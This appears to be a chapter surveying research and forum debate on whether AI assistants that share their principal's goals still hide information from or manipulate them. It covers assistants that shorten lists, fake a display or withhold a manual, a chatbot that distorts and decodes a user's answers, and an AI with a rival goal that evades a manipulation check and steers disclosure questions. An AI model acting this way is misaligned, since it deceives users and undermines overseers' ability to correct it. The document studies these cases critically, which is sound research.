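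The first example from Emmons and colleagues is reassuring. An assistant tries to install CUDA, a package for computing on graphics chips, on a machine that isn't keeping logs. The installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, and the average rises to 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though the log will show its failures. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant knows nothing the human can't see, the two always have a best joint plan in which the assistant hides nothing.

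They then look for cases where the assistant does hide something. They call an action *observation-interfering* if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the human more information. One signal is more informative than another if she could always reproduce the second from the first but not the reverse, as one can make a blurred photograph from a sharp one. Armstrong's valet had to put some album on top, but this assistant could show everything. They find three reasons why it might not.

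### Passing on what it knows

A human asks her computer to list the versions of CUDA she can install. Of the ten versions, only some are available, and only some of those work with her other software. The assistant knows which ones work, but it can't talk to her. It can only remove versions from the list. She scores 1 if she installs a version that works and 0 otherwise.

The assistant does best by removing every version that won't work. If five versions are available and two work, a random pick from the full list succeeds 40% of the time, while any pick from the shortened list succeeds. The principal doesn't need to know that the assistant has shortened the list.

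This incentive disappears if the assistant can send her everything it knows without any drawback, because it can then show the full list and say which versions work. Emmons and colleagues caution that real messages take time to read and that people may misunderstand them.

The principal also has to take the assistant's message seriously. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that senses that a shelf is about to collapse, which its operator can't see. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the next grasp is dangerous, which gives it an average payoff of 49 (0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840), so she would approve it if asked. The robot expects her to approve, and asking would reduce the payoff by 100, so it goes ahead without asking and the shelf collapses. If she understood that the robot asks only when something is wrong,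 she would stop it when it asked.

When an assistant can tell its principal only part of what it knows, letting it say more may also make it less likely to wait for her decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that can act at once or wait for a human who may switch it off. Giving the assistant one more possible message never lowers the best payoff the two can reach, but it can turn an assistant that always waits into one that almost never does. If the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, there is always a best plan in which it waits.

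Even without a channel, a person can learn something from the shortened list that she couldn't learn from the full one. If she knows that the assistant's policy is to remove exactly the versions that won't work, she knows that the remaining ones will. Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition of interference, which compares policies instead of single actions, and prove that there is always a best joint plan that avoids interference in this second sense.

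### Finding out what she prefers

In the second case, a human has to choose one of two machines to run a job. Each machine is built around either a graphics processor or an ordinary one, made by AMD or Intel. She cares a lot about the type of processor and only a little about the brand. The assistant doesn't know her preferences and will later have to choose a machine for her.

If both machines on offer are ordinary, her choice will reveal only which brand she likes. The assistant needs to know whether she prefers graphics machines or ordinary ones, so it can alter the display to make one of them appear to be a graphics machine and learn her preference from which one she picks.

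The right machine is worth 1 point now and 10 later. If the assistant starts with no idea of her preferences, an honest display gives her 1 now and an average of 5 later, for a total of 6. The false display gives her an average of only 0.5 now, because she gets her favourite brand only by luck, but the full 10 later, for a total of 10.5.

This is interference under both definitions, including the one that considers the whole policy. A human who played optimally could make the interference unnecessary by using her choice as a code, picking the first machine if she prefers graphics processors and the second if she doesn't. That also scores 10.5, but Emmons and colleagues think it implausible, because she and the assistant would have to agree on the code beforehand and she would have to ignore the brand.

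People can signal through their choices more naturally when doing so doesn't require a worse choice. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a robot that helps a human build one of two shapes from blocks. If the robot takes her moves literally and starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, she may have no move that will stop it from building that shape. A robot that reads her moves as hints builds the right shape, because she can show it what she wants by choosing between equally good moves.

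Two-way communication also removes the incentive to withhold information, since the principal can say what she prefers. Messages from the assistant don't help if she can't answer. The assistant could ask her what she prefers, but Emmons and colleagues say they have in mind assistants with so many decisions to make that constant questions would be a nuisance. In their example, though, one question would be enough.

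### Sparing her a harder choice

The third reason is that people make mistakes. In this example, neither side has private information. A human is about to run a command with one of two options, or flags. One flag is worth 0, and the other is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual page, which gives the better flag and how much better it is, or a short summary that gives only the better flag.

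The model assumes that she is "Boltzmann-rational", which means that she usually picks the better option but errs more often when the options are close in value. Her chance of picking an option is proportional to exp(β × its expected value), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β = 1, the results are:

| She reads | Values she compares | Chance she picks the better flag | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
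| Full manual | 7 and 0, or 1 and 0 | 99.9% or 73% | 3.862 |
| Summary | 4 and 0 | 98% | 3.928 |

The summary wins by about 0.07, so the assistant withholds the manual.

The human in the model makes mistakes when the choice hardly matters, and she can tell from the manual when that is the case. The summary prevents those mistakes because it leaves her to treat every choice as fairly important, but it also makes her slightly more likely to err when 7 points are at stake. Emmons and colleagues attribute the difference to the manual being longer and so easier to misread, but length plays no part in the calculation.

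The argument also doesn't apply to everyone who makes mistakes. The paper's appendix proves that if β is low enough, the full information is at least as good. With β = 0.1, for example, the manual gives her 2.60 on average and the summary 2.39. But for any level of reliability, scaling the rewards up or down can produce a game in which the best assistant interferes.

Neither a channel nor the second definition removes this incentive, because the assistant has no secret to pass on and nothing to find out, and the summary tells the human less even if she knows the assistant's policy. The incentive would disappear only if she chose optimally. Garber and colleagues find something similar for a human who makes no random errors but ignores what the assistant's behaviour implies. Giving her more information can then lower the payoff she shares with the assistant.

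### How much to hide

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which hiding things has a downside. A human chooses one of five products, each worth the sum of two features whose values are drawn at random between 0 and 1. The human sees only the first feature of each product. The assistant sees the second feature of some products and can hide up to four products from her. The simulation ran 30,000 trials for each setting, with β ranging from 0.01 to 100.

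When the human chose almost at random (β = 0.01) and the assistant could see two of the second features, it did best by hiding four products, which amounts to choosing for her. As she became more reliable, hiding products reduced the payoff more, because it wasted information that only she could see. The assistant had more reason to hide products when it had more private information, and when it had none, each extra product it hid lowered the payoff.

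One can work out the average payoffs at the two extremes from the rules of the game:

| Products hidden | Human picks at random, assistant sees 2 | Human never errs, assistant sees 0 | Human never errs, assistant sees 2 | Human never errs, assistant sees 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
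| 4 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

An assistant that sees two features should hide only one product from a careful human, which gains it just 0.02. If the human picks at random, the assistant gains 0.21 by taking over the decision, even though the human can see more. These figures come from simulated people who make one simple kind of error, so they don't show how much real users would gain.

### Is it deception?

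Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception". They point out that a human who knows the assistant's policy can still have calibrated beliefs, meaning that things she thinks 70% likely turn out true 70% of the time. Interference leaves her less certain without making her systematically wrong. This holds even if she isn't sure of the policy, as long as she gives the right probabilities to the policies the assistant might have.

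In the two-machine case, suppose half the pairs on offer really include a graphics machine and the assistant fakes the rest. A human who knows this will give each display an even chance of being real. She will still pick the kind she prefers, because the display might be real, so the trick works even though she knows about it.

But few users know their assistant's policy in this detail. Someone who takes the CUDA list at face value will believe that the missing versions aren't available, though some are. Someone who takes the machine display at face value will think she has chosen a graphics machine when none was on offer. Emmons and colleagues consider it realistic that people take what they see at face value, and people who do so may form false beliefs.

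### Would she call it manipulation?

Most people would welcome the shortened CUDA list because they want a version that works. They would probably agree to the shortening if the assistant told them about it. But someone who was curious about the other versions, or who planned to change her other software, might be annoyed to find the list incomplete.

The false display is much harder to defend. The assistant shows her something untrue to get her to reveal a preference she would have stated if asked. It does this for her benefit, and she does benefit, but many people would call it a trick.

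The summary is the hardest to judge. People often ask for summaries, and this one contains nothing false. It also doesn't depend on secrecy, because the calculation assumes that she knows the assistant's policy, whereas the hidden steering of Martin into faith might have failed if he had known about it. If the assistant said, "I'm giving you the short version because you make fewer mistakes with it", many people would thank it.

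Others would ask for the manual. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) cites evidence that people react badly when they feel that something, including an AI, threatens their autonomy. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) argues that chatbots should owe their users the kind of loyalty a trustee owes, but it would still let chatbots give information that could harm the user, such as facts about vaping. By that standard, an assistant would overstep if it refused to hand over a manual because its user might slip.

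Much therefore depends on whether she can get the manual by asking. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) argues that for a decision to be people's own, they must not only be told about an influence but also have real alternatives and be able to disagree. Emmons and colleagues likewise suggest that future assistants could tell users when they are interfering and let users override the interference. But an assistant that cares only about the shared payoff has a reason to withhold the override if it expects her to use it and choose badly. The same goes for the human who picks products at random. She may be glad to have the assistant choose for her, but if she wanted to choose for herself, it has taken the decision away without telling her.

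None of this refutes the claim, because the paper defines interference by comparing two actions that must give the same immediate reward. The human in the model therefore doesn't mind being shown less, which makes premise 2 false by stipulation. If losing the manual bothered her by even 0.07 points, and the reward function counted that, the assistant would give her the manual. But a larger benefit would outweigh a dislike of that size, as it did for the assistant that added up everything Martin wanted.

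The results are evidence against assuming that an assistant will not withhold information from its principal just because they share a reward function. Someone could describe a person's goals quite well by writing down how much she values the right flag, the right machine and the right product. But if they leave out that she also likes to see things for herself, the assistant will hide things from her.

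### Making the absence of manipulation a condition

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, don't expect shared goals to prevent manipulation, so they make the absence of inappropriate influence part of what it means for a human to be in control. They consider one decision, whether to shut the assistant down, and call an assistant *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- It is *obedient*: it shuts down whenever the human tells it to.
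- It ensures that the human is *vigilant*: she tells it to shut down whenever, on the information she has, letting it continue would be worse for her on average.
- It is *cautious*: shutting it down would not, on average, leave her worse off than a neutral baseline.

The third condition prevents the assistant from making itself so indispensable that even a vigilant human wouldn't dare switch it off. Carey and Everitt prove that an assistant that meets all three conditions will, on average, benefit the human or at least not harm her.

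Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot that may or may not be good for its user. It could leave her judgement alone and obey her. Or it could manipulate her into asking for the opposite of what she wants, and then do the opposite of what she asks. The manipulative chatbot still shuts down exactly when it should, so it is as good as the obedient one if judged only by when it shuts down. But if she came to care only about being obeyed, the manipulative chatbot would score −1, while one that had shut down would score 0. Carey and Everitt prove that only the chatbot's obedience and the user's vigilance together protect her against every such change of mind that leaves her as vigilant as before.

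They also show that an assistance game can produce this kind of manipulation. In their example, a human has one of three preferences, numbered 0, 1 and 2. If the assistant manipulates her, she reports the next number up, with 2 becoming 0. An assistant that knows this can manipulate her, decode her answer and give her what she wanted. This scores more than ⅔, whereas leaving her alone and obeying her scores exactly ⅔. If the assistant is wrong about how manipulation affects her, it decodes her answer wrongly and scores −⅔, while leaving her alone would still score ⅔.

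This is a stronger case against relying on shared goals than the summary is, because the assistant distorts what the human says and then relies on its own theory to correct the distortion. In both cases, though, the reward function doesn't penalize the manipulation enough to outweigh its benefit.

Shutdown instructability rules out only the threats, lies and silence that an assistant uses to avoid shutdown. Carey and Everitt accept that the assistant could still influence the human's mood, her preferences or her instructions about other things. It might cure cancer and also manipulate her into giving it more computing power, as long as she was better off overall. It might even manipulate her into being vigilant. The definition also would not forbid the false display of machines, which has nothing to do with shutdown.

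Vigilance and caution also depend on what is good for the human. Designers would need her true utility function to enforce them directly, and if they had it, they might as well maximise it, as with Armstrong's billionaire. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations instead, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of her, or favouring actions whose effects are small or reversible.

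## An assistant told not to manipulate its principal by his own standards

Carey and Everitt's conditions rule out only the manipulation that an assistant would use to avoid shutdown. In a comment on Byrnes's post *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Herd proposed a broader and simpler approach. The principal tells the assistant not to influence him in any way that he would consider manipulation, and asks it to tell him about borderline cases so that he can rule on them. The assistant would first explain what it takes manipulation to be, as Herd had suggested in 2024.

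Suppose Owen is deciding whether to sell his late mother's house, and he tells his assistant not to manipulate him by his own standards. The assistant thinks he should sell, because the roof needs work that he can't afford. It asks whether he would mind if it started with the roof, and whether it may bring up what his mother would have wanted. Owen says it can start with the roof but shouldn't bring up his mother. Someone else might have objected to the roof and allowed the mother, so the assistant could not have worked out Owen's answer from a general definition of manipulation.

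Herd doesn't think the instruction produces a sharp line between manipulation and help. He agrees with Byrnes that no such line exists, because people's long-term goals aren't settled and depend on what they happen to learn. Drawing the line takes judgement, but people can make that judgement themselves. He expects this to lead to a future that people like a lot, though not the one they would have liked most.

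Owen's instruction expresses what he wants, so an assistant that obeys it because he gave it is still only trying to do what he wants. The claim therefore doesn't fail just because he had to forbid manipulation. A developer's rule that applied even against his wishes would be a separate safeguard. The instruction also supports the claim's weaker premises. It helps the assistant tell what Owen counts as manipulation (premise 3), and if he says the instruction comes before everything else, it settles how much avoiding manipulation matters to him (premise 4). If an intent-aligned assistant would manipulate even Owen, the claim is unlikely to hold for principals who never mention the subject.

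### Why Byrnes doubts that the concept will hold

Byrnes works on how to make an AI safe if its motives resemble those of a human brain. He looked for a "True Name" for manipulation, the researcher John Wentworth's term for a definition precise enough that an AI can't satisfy it while defeating its purpose. He concluded that there probably isn't one, or at least not one that would help.

Byrnes starts his argument with how people use the words "counsel" and "manipulation". We tend to call an interaction counsel if it seems good to us and manipulation if it seems bad. He calls this an emotive conjugation, after a word game that Bertrand Russell made famous with "I am firm, you are obstinate, he is a pig-headed fool". Byrnes adds that the judgement has to be made before the interaction, because someone who has been successfully brainwashed will be very happy about it.

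The concept involves more than approval. In Byrnes's example, Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it. We feel that Bob is the one who really pressed the button. When we ask why it happened, we trace the causes back to somebody's will and stop there, as if nothing had caused that will. If we stop at Ahmed, he acted freely, but if we trace the causes through him to Bob, Bob manipulated him. We assign blame the same way, so if Bob brainwashes Ahmed into wanting to rob a bank, Bob is at least partly responsible for the robbery.

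Byrnes thinks this picture comes from a habit of treating our own surprise as a property of whatever surprised us. When we watch a woman drink coffee, we can't predict exactly how her hand will move, but we can predict that the coffee will reach her mouth. So we credit her with a source of unpredictable movement that serves a want, and we don't think of the want as having a cause. When we learn of a cause, the action seems less free. A man who learns that a hormone from his empty stomach makes him want lunch may feel slightly like its puppet. People also count the motives they approve of as their own and the others as urges that get in the way.

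In reality, all of Ahmed's wants have causes, even his deepest. Byrnes expects a capable AI to learn this, and to increasingly think about people the way we think about a pile of rocks we are trying to balance. We can choose not to think about where the rocks will end up, but it makes no sense to ask whether we are letting them decide for themselves. The better an AI can predict someone, the less use it has for distinguishing what he chose from what others made him choose.

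Byrnes points out that confused ideas don't always cause trouble. When he walks at night, the moon seems to follow him, because his visual sense of its distance is wrong. He could still plan flights to the moon for NASA, because he would use physics and ignore what he saw on his walk. An AI that became very good at modelling people would likewise plan with its good model of them and ignore its intuitive one. The idea of manipulation belongs to the intuitive model, so Byrnes doubts that it would effectively constrain the AI's plans.

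He is not reassured by what people do when they become skilled at influencing others. They mostly use the skill and give it a nicer name, which is why the self-help book is called *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. An AI that wanted paperclips and gradually shifted social norms in their favour might likewise think it was giving helpful advice.

Byrnes does allow for a better outcome. People have built science and governments while believing in this kind of free will, so a young AI that picked up the same intuitions might accomplish a lot, perhaps enough to end the period of greatest danger. He also considered making an AI that is excellent at engineering but too inept with people to manipulate anyone, even if it wanted to. He thinks it would be very hard to keep a competent AI that way.

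### Respecting an idea that one doesn't believe in

An assistant can respect a concept that it considers confused, so the argument about free will is weaker than it seems. If Owen thinks the number thirteen is unlucky, his assistant can avoid booking him in seat 13 without believing in luck. It only has to know what Owen would call unlucky. Similarly, it can avoid what Owen would call manipulation if it knows enough about him, and an AI that models people well should be good at this.

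Byrnes considers a design like this, in which an AI learns people's overall sense of which interactions are good or bad, including the views of the person it is dealing with. His worry is again that an AI that badly wanted some outcome might change that sense, not that the sense is confused. An assistant that strongly wanted seat 13 might spend years curing Owen of his superstition. The danger comes from that desire, because without it the assistant has no reason to change Owen's views.

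His account of free will creates a problem for the disclosure test, in which the principal judges an influence after hearing about it and its purpose. If people feel less free the more confidently others can predict them, a full description can make good advice sound sinister. Owen might feel manipulated if the assistant told him it had been 97% sure he would decide to sell once he heard about the roof, even though everything it said was true and he had agreed to hear about the roof first. If it had said only "I'd like to start with the repair costs", he would not have minded. Owen's judgment therefore depends partly on how the assistant describes the case, and the assistant can't avoid choosing a description.

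### Why the adviser can't simply be indifferent

An assistant with no stake in Owen's conclusions would have no motive to slant its descriptions. But Byrnes wants an adviser who cares whether people understand, especially when the subject is the dangers of AI. He imagines a "disagreeable nerd" who notices where people are confused and keeps looking for clearer ways to correct them.

One commenter pointed out that a conspiracy theorist or a religious believer can fit the same description. They mean well and badly want others to understand, but they are wrong, and it is hard for an adviser to tell which kind he is. The commenter thought it also mattered whether the listener had asked and how much was at stake, since we forgive a good deal of pushing from someone trying to get us out of a burning building.

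Another commenter suggested that the AI should aim for people to fully understand its evidence and arguments, but not for them to reach a particular conclusion. If they understood an argument and still dismissed it out of prejudice, the AI wouldn't press further. Owen's assistant would make sure that he could read the surveyor's report and then stop. This keeps most of what Byrnes wants from an explainer, and it gives the assistant much less reason to work on Owen's weak spots. Some reason remains, because the assistant still has to decide which arguments Owen needs to understand and when he has understood them. If it is sure of its conclusion, it may take his disagreement as a sign that he hasn't understood.

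A third proposal would have an AI answer people's questions without planning around what they will do with the answers. If it worried that a document they were writing would have bad results, it could leave them a note explaining why, but it shouldn't choose its framing throughout the discussion to change how the document turned out. The commenter accepted that this would make some advice worse, and would sometimes let the AI act with later consequences in mind if it did so openly and without pushing hard.

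### Cases that don't depend on free will

Several people who replied to Byrnes thought he had given up on the concept too quickly. One of them defined deception without mentioning free will. On this definition, an agent deceives a person when it tells them falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give them false beliefs, and they act on those beliefs in a way that furthers the agent's preferences. Bob's lie about the button fits this definition whether or not people have free will.

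Byrnes answered that a single example of manipulation can be described without mentioning free will, but that people who have thought in terms of free will all their lives attach many associations to the word "manipulation". He added that he hadn't meant to disprove the concept by tracing it to a mistake. Nobody has defined a sock mathematically, he noted, yet we can be almost certain that the word refers to something real. He wanted readers to be less certain of that about manipulation. Another commenter argued that even "wanting" has a sound basic meaning, since a system can control for something without any magic, as a thermostat controls for temperature. Byrnes agreed that such well-defined notions cover much of what we mean by wanting, and saw no point in arguing over whether they are what we "really" mean.

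The definition of deception is useful to Owen. It covers lying to him for his own good, because an assistant whose only preference is to serve him furthers that preference by getting him to sell. But the definition doesn't cover influence that leaves his beliefs accurate. Harms wrote under the same post that he worries about an AI warping his values by telling him a series of facts. In his example, the AI uses intense stories about the suffering of pigs to change how much he cares about pigs, and those stories could all be true.

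Some broader definitions proposed in the discussion would give the assistant more freedom than Owen intends. One commenter said that persuasion is counsel if it is for the listener's own good, and manipulation if it harms the listener and benefits the persuader. By that standard, secretly steering the widower Martin into a religion so that he would live longer was counsel. Another said that counsel helps a person reason more clearly about what is good, while manipulation misleads him or bypasses his reason. This definition is closer to how people ordinarily use the words and would protect Martin, but the assistant couldn't tell from it whether a moving, accurate story helps someone reason or bypasses his reason.

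In reply to claims that the problem is hopeless, one commenter pointed to consent. When people agree to let a therapist or life coach change them, we call it guidance. Someone replied that quite a few clients later feel manipulated by their therapist or coach, even excluding organisations most of us would call cults. A client who agrees to therapy is betting on the therapist's character and ability, and hasn't consented to everything the therapist might later do. Herd's proposal lets the client keep ruling on new methods as they come up, which most people can't do with a therapist. The clear cases also matter in practice, because Owen has far fewer cases to rule on if he and his assistant already agree about lies, threats and made-up deadlines.

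Wentworth gave a reason to think there is a precise concept to find. A general problem-solver splits a problem into parts and works on each. It could often do better on one part by taking over the resources it was using for another. A system that kept doing this would never finish anything complicated, so any very capable AI must have some way of stopping its own parts from manipulating each other. Wentworth guessed that there is one natural way to do this, though he called his argument "frustratingly non-constructive" because it doesn't show what that way is.

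Byrnes pictured a man with ten minutes to dry a wool sweater before he goes out. The hottest dryer setting would dry it in time but shrink it. The man won't sacrifice looking nice to get the sweater dry, because he keeps at the back of his mind that looking nice is why he wants it dry. Wentworth replied that the more likely failure is that the man focuses entirely on drying the sweater and loses sight of his purpose, as people really do. Byrnes agreed, but said that people notice afterwards and learn from it. The only lesson he drew for AI was that it should keep its supervisor's preferences in mind, drop any idea that would offend the supervisor, and learn from its slips. He thinks many people already consider this the obvious plan.

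Even if Wentworth is right, whatever keeps the parts of a program from interfering with each other may not match what Owen minds. Flattery, for example, has no effect on a planning routine. Byrnes made a similar point about AIs that might learn what manipulation is from their own case. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips will resist any change to that goal because the change would mean fewer paperclips. People, by contrast, are still finding out what they want, and they object to manipulation partly because it interferes with how they find out.

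### Pink ponies

Herd applied his proposal to a hypothetical AI that has some desire to avoid manipulating people and some desire for a future full of pretty pink ponies. He wrote that such an AI might manipulate people a little and produce a lot of ponies. He thought these desires would be tricky to balance in an AI that directly pursues values it has learned, but he was more hopeful about an AI that follows instructions.

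A commenter didn't want an AI to treat him in whatever way produced the most ponies, so long as he wouldn't call it manipulation. When he thinks about the story, he expects that the AI would severely manipulate him if he were a character in it, and that as a character he would never notice anything wrong.

Herd replied that if the principal asked the AI to disclose anything he might consider manipulative, it would have to say that it likes ponies a lot, that it plans to keep presenting possible futures in ways that emphasise how wonderful ponies are, and that it expects him to come to agree. The principal could accept this or forbid it, and he would have more chances to object later. Herd argued that if the AI never broke the principal's standards and he ended up wanting ponies, then a future with ponies must have been one of the many he would like. Herd thought it contradictory to suppose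 that an AI could bring someone to accept what he now finds repugnant without ever manipulating him by his own standards. Herd also applied this reasoning to hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. If an honest and corrigible AI persuaded a person to prefer a future full of it, that person probably liked such futures a lot.

Whether this is a contradiction depends on what the standards cover. If Owen objects only to certain methods, such as lies and pressure, an assistant could lead him almost anywhere by methods he allows, as in Armstrong's gentle and enjoyable hour of conversation. If he also objects to anyone steering him towards a conclusion they have picked in advance, that conversation violates his standards, however pleasant it is. Herd's version of the instruction is much stronger than a list of forbidden methods, because the AI has to admit that it is promoting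 ponies. But Owen ending up happy with the result is poor evidence that he always liked it, because successful brainwashing also leaves people happy.

The commenter said that after such a confession he would switch the AI off, and that whoever made it confess had done good work. But he doubted it would come to that. An AI that wanted ponies could keep him from asking the question, or arrange for somebody else to ask it. It could also act early to make the honest answer less alarming, for instance by handing the choice of pictures to another program so that it could truthfully deny choosing them. He suspected that the standards for honesty would leave the AI room to act strategically. He said switching off one AI would also be "cold comfort" if someone else kept theirs running a few days later.

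He saw no paradox in an AI steering him away from a question without triggering its own check for manipulation. It would look for actions that both produce the intended behaviour in him and pass the check, and he expected that an outside observer would call the result manipulation. He compared himself to the record players in Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. For every record player, someone can make a record whose vibrations shake it to pieces. People are complicated too, and anyone who understands a person well enough can find ways to nudge them.

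The critic's point applies to Herd's procedure even if the AI does nothing sinister. An assistant that talks with Owen all day makes thousands of small choices about order and emphasis, and it can't report them all. In Herd's example the AI offers to describe "the biggest one", but the AI also decides which one that is. Owen can ask for a random sample of the others, or have a different AI check the record, but only if he thinks of it.

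In his last reply, Herd said that he and the critic had different AIs in mind. The critic's AI wants ponies and is obstructed by a manipulation detector. Herd's AI wants to avoid manipulating its principal, because he told it not to and it wants to follow his instructions. It uses its whole mind to detect manipulation, so it could evade detection only by fooling itself, which Herd allowed was possible. He thought that an AI that follows instructions needs almost no extra training to want to avoid manipulation, whereas the developers of an AI trained to have good values must hope that training made it want this more than anything else.

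### Looking for gaps and falling into them

The two of them described different ways an assistant could exploit a vague standard. In the critic's version, the assistant has a rival goal and looks for forms of influence that Owen's standard doesn't forbid. In the other version, its only aim is to do what Owen wants, but it works hard at a task he has given it and chooses a manipulative method because it has misjudged what he would mind.

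An invented calculation shows how the second kind of mistake can happen. Owen has decided to sell the house and wants to clear it by spring, so he asks his assistant to help him keep to that plan. The assistant thinks of 1,000 possible reminders, 100 of which he would call manipulative if he understood them. One of these mentions that his mother's garden is going wild. The assistant might class this as a plain fact about the property, but the reminder works by making him feel guilty. Suppose the assistant recognises each manipulative reminder 99% of the time and its errors are independent. On average, it misses one of the 100.

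If it then picked at random from the reminders that passed, it would send a manipulative one about once in 900 times. But suppose it sends the reminder most likely to get Owen to act, and the manipulative ones all work better than the honest ones. Then it will send a manipulative reminder if the check misses even one, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The table shows how this chance grows with the number of manipulative reminders it considers, and how far a second, equally accurate check would reduce it if the two checks made unrelated mistakes.

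| Manipulative reminders considered | Chance of sending one after one check | Chance after two independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 10% |

The assistant manipulates Owen here even though it wants only to help him and is right about him 99% of the time. This is a problem for the claim, because hard selection magnifies a small error enough to make premise 3 fail. Byrnes's point about the disagreeable nerd makes this problem harder to avoid, since much of what people want from an assistant requires it to care about how it affects them.

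The same calculation counts against Herd's view if the assistant has even a very weak preference for ponies. He thought the principal's wishes would win as long as the AI was more motivated to follow instructions than to make ponies. But instructions leave a lot open. When nothing else decides between the replies that pass its check, an AI with a slight preference for ponies will choose the one that favours them most, just as an AI with a strong preference would, and it will do so in every conversation.

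The two assistants differ in how they respond to their own fallibility. The one that wants ponies gains from each gap in Owen's standard and has no reason of its own to close it. It may even prefer checks that share its blind spots. Byrnes's prediction that a desire not to manipulate would be "no constraint at all" is about an AI of this kind, one that wants paperclips instead of ponies. The prediction is a strong reason not to rely on the instruction if the assistant may have a rival goal, but the claim that an assistant would refrain from manipulation covers only one that is trying to do what its principal wants.

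The assistant without a rival goal does worse by its own standards whenever it manipulates Owen by mistake. If it understands the calculation, it has reason to suspect any reminder that looks far more effective than the rest. It can choose on other grounds, such as clarity, and accept that Owen may be a week late. It can also run a second check, though this helps much less if both checks rest on the same mistaken picture of him. Herd asked how superintelligent an AI could be if it wanted to avoid manipulating people and did so anyway. A very intelligent one should at least know that it makes such errors, which makes the reminder about the garden the sort of borderline case that Owen asked to hear about.

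## Judging influence by what the principal's possible future selves would approve

Owen's instruction protects him only from influence that he or his assistant can recognise as manipulation. The Alignment Research Center, or ARC, a research group that Christiano founded, described influence that a person never recognises, even afterwards. In its example, a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible makes a ten-second advertisement. A viewer, here called Ruth, watches it and thinks no more about it. Five years later she decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes herself to making them.

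If an assistant judged the advertisement by asking Ruth five years later, it would conclude that the marketer had done her a favour. Ruth could look back over everything she had thought in those years and find nothing wrong.

The example comes from an appendix to ARC's 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which is about how to train an AI to tell people honestly what it knows. The report deals with questions that have clear answers in terms people understand, such as whether a diamond is still in a vault when someone may have tampered with the camera. "Did this advertisement manipulate me?" has no such clear answer. Even with honest answers about plain facts, Ruth can't tell random noise in her surroundings from a clever plan that works for reasons she doesn't understand. So ARC looked for a test that wouldn't require anyone to recognise manipulation.

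### Asking the Ruths who saw something else

ARC's idea relies on subtle manipulation being rare unless somebody selects their actions very carefully. Ruth could have seen any of a great many advertisements that evening, and beforehand she didn't much care which. Almost all the people she might have become still think a world devoted to paperclips would be terrible, and only the Ruth who saw this advertisement disagrees.

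A commenter on Byrnes's post *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* summarised the resulting test, with low confidence. The assistant takes an action only if the principal's long-term future selves, across all the actions it could have taken, approve of that action on the whole. For Ruth, the test would go like this:

1. The assistant considers everything it could do, such as showing her any one of 1,000 advertisements.
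2. It predicts whom she would end up trusting to judge for her in each case. Today's Ruth chooses whom to trust tomorrow, usually herself a day older. That person chooses the next, and so on for a long time.
3. Each of these later judges considers the action in question and can ask an honest AI what it would lead to.
4. The assistant combines their verdicts and acts only if the result is favourable.

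The judges need the honest AI because 999 of them never saw the advertisement and don't live in the world it produced. If they ask what that world looks like, the AI tells them it is full of paperclips. If each of the 999 then rates the advertisement −10 and the converted Ruth rates it +10, the average is −9.98, so the assistant doesn't show her the advertisement.

An average can go wrong if the converted Ruth is enthusiastic enough. If she rated the advertisement +10,000, the average would be just above zero and it would pass. A majority vote would prevent this, but it would also ignore how strongly each self feels. (ParetoUD, the rule from Bob's case that gives every possible self a veto, would block the advertisement too, but would also let one odd self block something that all the others wanted.)

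The test also handles cases where making Ruth contented is easier than serving her well. If the assistant makes Ruth easy to please in one future, her possible selves in the other futures still judge that future by their own standards.

Protecting Ruth from somebody else's advertisement is harder, because the assistant has to consider what the marketer might have done as well as what it might have done itself. ARC wasn't sure that people could get answers to such questions from an AI. Christiano pointed out another problem in a discussion with Dai. If two AIs are both trying to change Ruth's values in the same way, and the second succeeds whenever the first fails, varying the first one's actions doesn't change what she ends up wanting. He hoped to solve this by varying everyone's decisions at once, but didn't know whether that was realistic.

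All of this depends on the AI answering honestly. An AI trained by people who grade its answers may learn to give answers they would believe. Friedl (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to make it honest, even if the feedback is perfect. The proof doesn't rule out methods that examine the AI's internals, or methods that usually work. An assistant that is trying to do what Ruth wants would presumably answer her honestly, but developers can't be certain from an AI's behaviour that they have built such an assistant.

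### Cats and dogs

The commenter also worked through a less sinister case. Suppose Ruth cares equally about cats and dogs, and her assistant has a long list of experiences that would shift her one way or the other. The first experience she has shifts her by half a point, the second by a quarter and the third by an eighth, so the order matters, and giving her all of them wouldn't produce a neutral result. An assistant that preferred cats could start with three experiences that favor cats and shift her by seven-eighths of a point.

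After three experiences there are eight possible Ruths, spaced evenly from seven-eighths of a point towards dogs to seven-eighths towards cats. If each experience is equally likely to favour either animal, the average view of these Ruths is zero, which is where she started. More experiences fill in the range between −1 and 1 but don't change the average. An assistant that acted on the average would keep treating cats and dogs equally on her behalf, and would gain nothing by choosing experiences that favour cats.

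Each of the eight Ruths has come to prefer one animal, so none of them holds the average view. Ruth's views can still drift under this test, but it can stop the assistant from exploiting the way they happen to drift.

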